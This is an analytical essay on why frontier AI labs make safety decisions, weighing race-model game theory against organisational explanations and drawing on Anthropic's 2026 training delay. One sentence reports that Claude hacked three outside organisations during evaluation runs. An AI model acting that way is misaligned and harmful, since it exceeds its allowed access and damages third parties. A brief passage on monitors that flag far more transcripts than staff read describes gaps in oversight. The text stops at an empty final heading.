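# Institutional and rational-actor explanations of safety decisions inside frontier AI labs

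## Safety decisions at frontier AI labs and the rival ways to explain them

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies decide how long to test a model, whether to release it, which safety rules to publish and when to stop a training run, often without a law that dictates the answer. Explanations of these decisions fall into two broad kinds. A rational-actor explanation treats the lab as one decision-maker with stable goals that chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. An organisational explanation derives the decision from what happens inside the lab or from its social surroundings, including standing procedures, conflict between teams, professional norms, the wish to look legitimate and everyday working practices. Both kinds can often explain the direction of a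 decision, but they differ more over its timing and form, and over what would have changed it.

### One delay, explained twice

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The start moved from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Small-scale research continued. Amodei called the step proactive and denied that a security incident had prompted it, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.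 He could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" by January, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

The delay makes sense if Anthropic is treated as a single calculating actor. Anthropic lost ground to rivals during the six weeks, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, a phrase that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes. But it probably lost less ground than it otherwise would have, because OpenAI had paused training of its own most advanced models in September. In return, Anthropic got a lower chance of theft or of a damaging failure, and a stronger position in Washington, where Amodei was asking for a law that would slow every frontier developer. Restraint is also partly an investment under the "Race to the Top" theory that Amodei (2026)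 describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice.

A sceptic can make the same calculation but assume less flattering goals. Tech Trenches' newsletter essay *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, that new versions of its Fable and Mythos models had shipped ten days before the listing, and that nobody outside the company can check either the old start date or the new one. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though the essay concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors took the news. The essay also reports that Anthropic's listing prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned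 the delay among the risks to investors. If so, Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced it, and the reasons for the delay may not explain the timing of the announcement.

The other explanation starts with the engineers and machines that a pretraining run needs. In the preceding months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reported. It had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training. Staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. All this followed a series of incidents at several labs, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's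 latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that the company's model, Claude, had hacked three outside organisations. On this reading, the delay happened because security and alignment work had piled up and the people who would have started the run were busy with it, not because anyone had calculated that six weeks was the optimal delay. In January, certain managers will judge whether the work is finished.

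The staffing evidence is not strong. Scripps News and UNN both report that Anthropic used the delay to make the transfers, which is consistent with a leader who chose to wait and then used the time. Establishing whether the decision to wait came before the transfers would require the date of each transfer and the name of whoever first proposed waiting. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the general difficulty in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has its choice forced by circumstances in ways that are hard to see.

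### What counts as a safety decision

A safety decision is a lab's choice about testing, releasing, restricting, pausing or governing a model because of the harm it might do. Decisions about releases are the ones outsiders can see. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced concerns. The article quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

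Many important safety decisions are made before a release and out of public view. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives as examples of consequential go/no-go decisions the approval of a costly pretraining run, the scaling-up of experiments, the deployment of a model inside the company, and the weakening of oversight over AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The範囲 of decisions one considers affects which explanation looks good. The rational-actor explanation fits a launch date, which resembles the choice of a single mind, better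 than it fits hundreds of small judgements about alerts and test sets made by different people in different weeks.

The words "because of the harm" also exclude some decisions. Techzine's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 and IPO* describes two OpenAI decisions from June 2026. The first was a business decision to postpone its share listing to 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, would not accept a valuation below a trillion dollars. The second was to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners for security reasons, but the US government had asked for the phased release and was approving access customer by customer. Neither OpenAI's goals nor its routines explain much about a restriction that came from the state.

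### Who decides

Senior people still make the go/no-go decisions, though labs divide the authority differently. Pistillo and colleagues list responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees. A responsible scaling officer is the executive accountable for carrying out a lab's safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

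Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Company leadership decides, and the board's safety and security committee oversees the process and can hold up a release. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business, which is a public benefit corporation. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that the corporation's directors must consider interests beyond those of shareholders but decide for themselves how to weigh them. The foundation's board has eleven members, and all except Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company who see the overlap as a conflict of interest.

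OpenAI's lower-level reporting lines changed in 2026. After its safety chief left in July, Mia Glaese, vice-president for research and safety, took charge of the safety department, and the post of Head of Preparedness remained, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish daily Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that merging safety with research would give safety engineers an earlier say in design and launch decisions. It also means that one vice-president can settle a dispute between the two. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its separate preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

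Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2024, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to deploy a model of concern, and they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, a number designed to grow to a majority. The Trust therefore influences safety decisions indirectly, through its choice of directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no foundation or trust above it. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework leave the response to a dangerous capability to internal governance bodies, such as its Responsibility and Safety Council.

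Outsiders have gained some view into safety decisions at frontier AI labs, but little power over them. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. At most labs, however, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything the lab does.

The people with formal authority to approve a model can also base their decisions only on the information that staff and software pass up to them. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

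### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison faced the same problem in explaining the decisions of governments. In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade of the island. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) complained that most analysts explained such events as though a country were a person with a purpose. He offered two other models and applied all three to the blockade. This was a hard test for his alternatives, because one would expect the rational model to do best when a small group of men deliberates under the threat of nuclear war.

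An analyst using the rational actor model explains why the United States chose a blockade by showing that it was the best means to the country's end. Kennedy's advisers considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The air strike was very attractive, but the Air Force could not guarantee that it would destroy every missile, and a strike big enough to prevent retaliation would take at least 500 sorties and kill Russians. The blockade was firm but not rash. It left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any fight would be at sea near Florida, where the American navy was far stronger.

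The rational-actor model infers goals from actions. It assumes that if a nation did something, it must have had a goal that the action served. This inference is powerful, but it is also the model's weak point. The two versions of a calculating Anthropic described above both delay the training run, though one cares about safety and the other about its share price. Unless the analyst specifies the lab's goals before looking at the decision, the model will fit nearly anything.

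An analyst using the organisational process model asks which organisations produced which parts of an event, and by what routines. Allison's best example is the timing of the decisive photographs, which were taken on 14 October. A U-2 spy plane had gone down over mainland China on 9 September. The committee that approved such flights feared losing another, so it kept them to the edge of Cuban airspace and towards the east of the island, while the missiles were in the west. An agent in Cuba saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but his report took nine days to reach CIA headquarters. It arrived two days after the intelligence chiefs had met and concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 4 October the committee considered a special flight over the west. Each office did its usual job at its usual speed, and the resulting timing gave Kennedy a week to deliberate.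 He thought he would probably have chosen less prudently if the pictures had come a week later.

The governmental politics model instead explains a decision by who bargained with whom and who prevailed. In Allison's 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, while the men closest to him, his brother Robert and his counsel Theodore Sorensen, wanted a blockade. Kennedy distrusted the CIA after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, and with congressional elections weeks away he could not risk looking weak. The blockade resulted from this bargaining. Penn State World Campus' *The Essence of Decision*, which summarises the book, lists formal authority, control of resources, expertise and control of information as the sources of a player's influence. A lab's safety team may have plenty of expertise but very little authority.

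Allison compares this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would naturally assume at first that one player with a plan is making them. After several games, the viewer might suspect a loose alliance of departments, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players with different aims bargaining over every move. For Anthropic's delay, the equivalent questions are what the company stood to gain, which procedures brought weight security to its leaders' attention that autumn, and who argued for waiting. The answers to all three could be true at once. Political scientists, including Bendor and Hammond in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), have argued over how well Allison built the models, but his point that an analyst's question determines which evidence they select has lasted.

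Later organisational research adds two kinds of explanation that Allison's models mostly lack. Institutional accounts focus on the field around a lab. In these accounts, organisations copy the forms that regulators, peers and professions regard as proper, sometimes without changing what they do, and people act as someone in their role ought to. Practice-based accounts start with daily work, such as how an engineer interprets an odd log entry or which warnings a team has learned to ignore.

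### How the explanation changes the remedy

Allison thought the choice of model had consequences, and used nuclear deterrence as his example. If governments calculate, they can prevent an attack by making sure that neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, since attacking would then be suicidal. If attacks result from organisational routines, preventing them depends on who can physically launch a rocket and what happens when a force goes on alert. In 1914 the tsar had to choose between full mobilisation and none, however carefully he calculated, because his army had no procedure for a partial one.

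AI policy also depends on which explanation is right. If labs weigh costs and benefits, policy should penalise carelessness, make labs liable for it, subsidise security and, above all, bind rival labs too, so that cautious labs don't fall behind. In one small test case, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, while Amodei asked for a law requiring 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is correct, a rule that applied to every lab should close most of it. Amodei does not think the threat of lawsuits would be enough. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, he asks for regulation in addition to existing liability.

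Penalties do less if the problem lies in routines, because a fine does not affect how an engineer judges an alert on a busy evening unless somebody has turned it into a procedure. The better remedy is then to give the people who have the information the authority to stop work. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line may pull without punishment, and the trading halts that stock exchanges fix in advance so that nobody has to decide in a panic. They ask labs to name the owner of each consequential decision and to show that someone has used a stop mechanism or tested it under observation. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative measure. They also warn that staff could log objections after the fact, leaving a record of dissent that could never have altered anything.

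If people in labs mostly do what they think a responsible person in their job does, then strengthening professional norms should improve safety decisions. This could be done through codes of practice, training, and protection for those who refuse. There is some sign that such norms exist. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing there, stayed, and said publicly that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. It is less clear that such norms can stop a training run when the person who holds them has no power over it.

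A remedy that doesn't fit the lab's problem can fail. If the problem is the lab's routines, heavy penalties may mostly produce paperwork, since that is what a court can inspect. At a lab that decides purely by weighing costs and benefits, a stop officer whom the chief executive can replace will last only until the first expensive stop. One remedy can also lead to the other. A large enough fine might persuade a board to create a stop authority and not interfere with it, but whether anyone then used it would depend on the lab's routines and the staff below the board.

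## The lab as a single rational actor: what race models predict

If a lab weighs benefits and drawbacks, the hardest part of predicting its safety decisions is accounting for its rivals, because how much it loses by being cautious depends on what they are doing. Economists and AI researchers study this problem with race models, games in which competing developers trade safety against speed. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

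### A race that teams run once

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

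A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e is high when the winner takes the whole market. The other parameter, μ, measures how much ability counts compared with corner-cutting. When μ is large, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

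Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. This is less odd than it sounds, since a lab may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the team gains εse/μ. Against that, its AI is now slightly more likely to fail in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, and therefore

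s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that figure is above 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a precaution level of s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Four teams each choose s = 1/4, and the risk is 75%. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and four teams run a 50% risk.

The teams end up at this equilibrium even though they would all prefer that everyone be careful. If two teams both chose full safety, each could expect a payoff of 0.5, twice the 0.25 it gets in equilibrium. But if one of them then cut its safety to 0.9, it would win about 60% of the time and expect 0.536. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where a further cut would no longer raise a team's expected payoff.

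The risk of disaster is higher when the teams know each other's abilities. The most able team then always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to be less safe by more than Δ. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to undercut the leader on safety. But leads are usually small. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a fifth with four, so the risk of disaster rises to 67% and 80%. The risks are the same in this example if each team knows only its own ability, because weak teams then gamble on low safety.

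In a race model, a team that is further ahead can take more precautions and still win. I would put less weight on the finding that learning about ability makes the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all teams choose their precautions once, at the same time, so none can respond to a rival's carelessness. Real labs watch each other for years and can adjust their precautions in response.

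### When rivals can respond

In September 2026, after Amodei's first call to pace the frontier, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Their model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), has two firms, each of which can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

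A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does. A firm that races instead gains capability faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. These two quantities divide the model into three regions.

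In one of their examples Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the dividing lines at hazards of 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is also constant whenever capability runs ahead of safety, the payoffs, per unit of a firm's starting profit, are these:

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
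| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms race because racing is better for both, and no agreement would help. At 1.2, the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too, so what they do depends on what each expects of the other.

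Fear of a race can keep both firms pacing, which is the better outcome. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, and after any breach both race forever. Under some conditions on the hazard, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety research helps because it leaves less to gain by racing, and in this model that effect outweighs the added appeal of racing at lower risk.

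The threat works only if a firm notices the breach. Labs use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh also let a firm hide its capability for a fixed lag, L. A firm that cheats can race for that long before its rival reacts, and it keeps the resulting lead of L(1 − g). In the example above, with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 units of time and 0.410 if the lag is 1, so the pact fails at the longer lag. The break-even lag is about 0.6. Pacing survives any lag when the hazard is very high, and fails even without secrecy when the hazard is low. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to evaluators such as METR who work inside the lab.

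This seems to contradict the older model, in which information raises the risk, only because the two concern different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a lab a reason to hurry, whereas seeing whether the rival is racing gives it a way to deter the race. An inspector who reports on a lab's speed and safeguards may therefore reduce the risk, while a public ranking of capabilities may increase it.

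### Who bears the danger

A lab that speeds up also puts its rivals at risk, and it has no selfish reason to count their losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this effect from the contest for commercial leadership. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

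Most of the gap in catastrophe risk comes from the contest between labs. When Gan removes the contest first and leaves the labs ignoring each other's losses, more than 90% of the gap closes. The share depends on the order of removal and averages 65% over the two orders, or 44% if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan also predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

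The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race. It isn't evidence that the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic is that strong.

A more pessimistic argument, which first appeared in December 2025, holds that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference at all to a racing lab. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops it with the mathematics of investment timing, but the core takes a few lines. Suppose that some lab will deploy a dangerous system, that it goes wrong with probability q whoever deploys it, and that this costs every lab D. A safe deployment is worth V to the lab that goes first and S to the one that comes second.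 Then

going first is worth (1 − q)V − qD, and coming second is worth (1 − q)S − qD.

The difference in expected payoff between going first and coming second is (1 − q)(V − S), which does not depend on D. If q is one half, V is 10, S is 0 and D is 100, going first is worth −45 and coming second −50. A calculating lab therefore deploys the system even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the set of such cases the "suicide region". The region grows with D, because a larger D lowers the expected payoff from deployment without making any lab less willing to go first. For the same reason, Tan expects that a serious accident short of extinction would not stop the race.

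The algebra is correct, but it assumes that q is the same whatever the lab does. If holding back lowers q, D matters a great deal. In the example, holding back becomes the better choice if it lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to anything below 45%. Tan replies that a race is already under way and that a lab must take its rival's acceleration as given, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know that slowing down can change what the rival does. The disagreement is about whether lab leaders believe their own restraint changes the odds. Mathematics cannot settle that, but it does provide a way to distinguish the two accounts, because Tan's predicts that labs will not become more careful as they come to think a shared catastrophe more likely or more severe.

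Liability works differently because it falls on the lab that caused the harm, so it does not cancel out. In Tan's two-player game, liability removes the suicide region if it reaches 2D, the total loss to both players. No court could collect after an extinction, but Tan argues that a lab cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, so the fear of paying for a survivable one deters both kinds of failure. Liability is also limited by what a company owns, and 2D may be far more than that.

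### Why a promise to pause is hard to believe

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange.

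A commitment is credible if the lab will still have a reason to keep it when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. A promise to pause can bring benefits as soon as a lab makes it. Rivals may relax, worried researchers may join, and legislators may leave the company alone. The disadvantage comes later, when a model is ready and the lab has promised to wait. By then the lab has already had most of the benefits, and its lead may have shrunk. It can be rational to make the promise and later break it, as Anthropic arguably found when, in early 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause. Rivals can work this out too, and they will not slow down because of a promise they expect the lab to break.

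*Racing to Ruin* treats stopping as permanent, so a firm gives up a great deal to send that signal. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and find it best to stop too. If the news is delayed, each firm would rather confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and if the delay is long enough, neither may ever stop. If trust is too low, meaning that a firm thinks it too likely that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also find that better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. This can prevent a pause that both firms would otherwise have made at once.

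A promise is easier to keep if it changes what the winner gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Each firm pledges a share of any enormous future profits to good causes. Losing is then less painful because part of the winner's prize goes to something the loser also values, which has the same effect as lowering the enmity e. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 pledge half the prize and regard the donated money as 20% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to about 0.56, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. Each firm's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.25 to about 0.59, even though it may have to give away half the prize.

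Bova and colleagues then find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. They also suggest that the pledge take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no firm risks being the only one bound. But these results concern firms that are still competing. They concede that a firm that had won might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

### People and language models in an idealised race

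All these models assume players who work out their best option. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or both shared them if they were level.

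Only players who won or tied risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over an average race of nine rounds, a pair that always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while a pair that always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum.

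Yet people chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and at 90%. The researchers had preregistered this comparison and expected a difference. People's appetite for risk, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices either. This isn't necessarily irrational, because the structure of the race gives even careful people a reason to choose Unsafe. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round in nine wins the race and, even at the 90% maximum, carries only a 10% chance of losing everything. Playing that one round raises a player's expected score from 59 points to about 99.

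The paper's title is based on analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest pattern is that players responded to their rival's last move. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly even race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind led players to choose Unsafe is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant and disappears if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, even the response to the rival falls just short of significance.

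*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, compared 340 of the human records with 420 from seven language models, 60 from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The researchers sorted the records into eleven typical patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the people, but nearly every record from the two Claude models fell into two of them. A sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as cautious or bold could move a model's Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

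The differences among people matter most for the theory, because race models usually give every player the same goals and look for one strategy that all of them follow. Pham and colleagues report that an evolutionary version of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. People's Unsafe play showed no such drop. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the prediction, playing Unsafe on almost every move at the lowest risk and on almost none at the highest. This does not mean that it calculates expected payoffs well. When the team tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Nobody gave that test to the seven models in the comparison.

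A frontier lab has a board, forecasts and billions of dollars at stake, so it might calculate better than an online volunteer playing for points. The experiment also left out the shared catastrophe that is central to the arguments of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh. I conclude only that labs may respond more reliably to a rival's last move than to an estimate of danger, and that a model that assumes identical labs may miss much of what they do.

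### Predictions about labs

The models disagree on several points, but together they yield predictions that outsiders can check, provided that the analyst fixes the lab's goals beforehand.

- Rivals: a lab shortens its tests and relaxes its rules after a rival releases a strong model or cuts corners. It slows down when it can see rivals slowing down, so pauses like those of 2026 should come in clusters or with conditions attached. More competitors of similar strength mean less caution.
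- Lead size: a lab with a comfortable lead delays releases more readily than one that is level or behind, and the same lab becomes less careful as its lead shrinks.
- Secrecy: agreements to slow down hold better where outsiders can see internal models soon after labs build them. A lab that wants mutual restraint asks for inspection of its rivals as well as itself.
- Liability: caution rises most with costs that fall on the lab alone, such as lawsuits, lost customers or stolen model weights. On Tan's account, a higher estimate of a catastrophe that would hit everyone changes little. On Fudenberg and Koh's, it makes restraint more likely.
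- Reputation: a lab keeps an expensive promise while staff, customers and regulators can see whether it does, and while their future goodwill is worth more than the delay costs. It breaks or rewrites the promise when a large prize is close, or when rivals have not matched it.

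## The lab as an organisation: what routines, politics, institutions and practice predict

The race models work only if someone at the lab can gather the facts about danger and rivals, weigh them, and get everyone else to act on the conclusion. Organisational explanations start from the ways companies fall short of this.

### Limited attention and standing routines

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that a person deciding alone cannot come close to full rationality, because there are too many options and too much to find out about each. He later called this condition bounded rationality. People cope by satisficing, which means setting a standard, looking at options one at a time and taking the first that meets it. An organisation helps them by dividing up the problem and providing routines, which are standing procedures that deal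 with most matters without fresh thought.

Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of companies on these ideas in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, managers look for new methods mainly when results fall below a target, and they look first near the problem and near what they already do. They attend to conflicting goals one at a time, so nobody has to rank them. Cyert and March tested the theory on a department store. To price a standard item, a buyer divided its cost by 0.6 and rounded to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $9 sold for $14.95. With rules like this one, they predicted 188 of 197 prices to the penny.

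If labs follow routines, the length of a safety test depends more on the procedure used for the last model than on the danger of the new one. Staff test for the dangers they already have tests for, and handle unfamiliar ones with the nearest existing procedure. The lab changes its rules after a visible failure, and the change addresses little beyond that failure. In race models, the same decisions depend on what rivals do, so a lab keeping to its usual test schedule in the week of a rival's big launch is evidence for routine.

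Routines can also make an organisation safer. Bendor and Hammond point out that Simon admired routines because people who handle familiar events by habit can focus on new ones. An organisation can even be more reliable than anyone in it. In the Polaris missile programme, for example, several teams worked separately on the same key component. If n teams each succeed independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three independent teams that each have a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw would together find it about 94% of the time. But if all three rely on the same test set, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and their combined chance can fall as low as 60%.

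### Who wins the argument

Bendor and Hammond ask why, in Allison's governmental politics model, a president would bargain with officials he can dismiss. They find two reasons in the research on bureaucracy. Some officials have supporters outside the administration, for instance in Congress, who can make trouble for the president. Others know something he doesn't. Bargaining openly would alert him to his ignorance, so these officials do better to influence which problems and options reach him.

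A lab's chief executive can also dismiss most of the people who disagree with him. We should therefore expect safety staff to prevail when they have allies he cannot dismiss or easily replace, such as directors, government officials, large investors or scarce researchers who might leave with them. Without such allies, we should expect safety staff to lose often, even when they have the better evidence. If the lab weighed evidence as a single rational actor, it wouldn't matter who presented it.

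The organisation chart also affects who settles these contests. Bendor and Hammond take their example from Warner Schilling's study of the American defence budget for 1950. One plan of the time would have replaced the separate services with commands for all-out war, limited war and continental defence. The Air Force and the Navy were then arguing over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea, and the plan would have moved that argument inside a single command. The Air Force's internal argument over tactical and strategic aircraft would have become a contest between two commands. Both disputes would have continued, but different people would have settled them. By the same reasoning, if a lab merges safety with research, as OpenAI has, fewer disputes over testing time should reach its chief executive.

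People who want the same thing can still disagree about the facts, so not every disagreement is political. Bendor and Hammond expect such people to argue over evidence first and to bargain only as a last resort. Two teams that settle a dispute by running another test probably share a goal, while a team that drops its objection to the launch date in return for an extra week of testing is bargaining.

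### Copying other labs, and policies without effect

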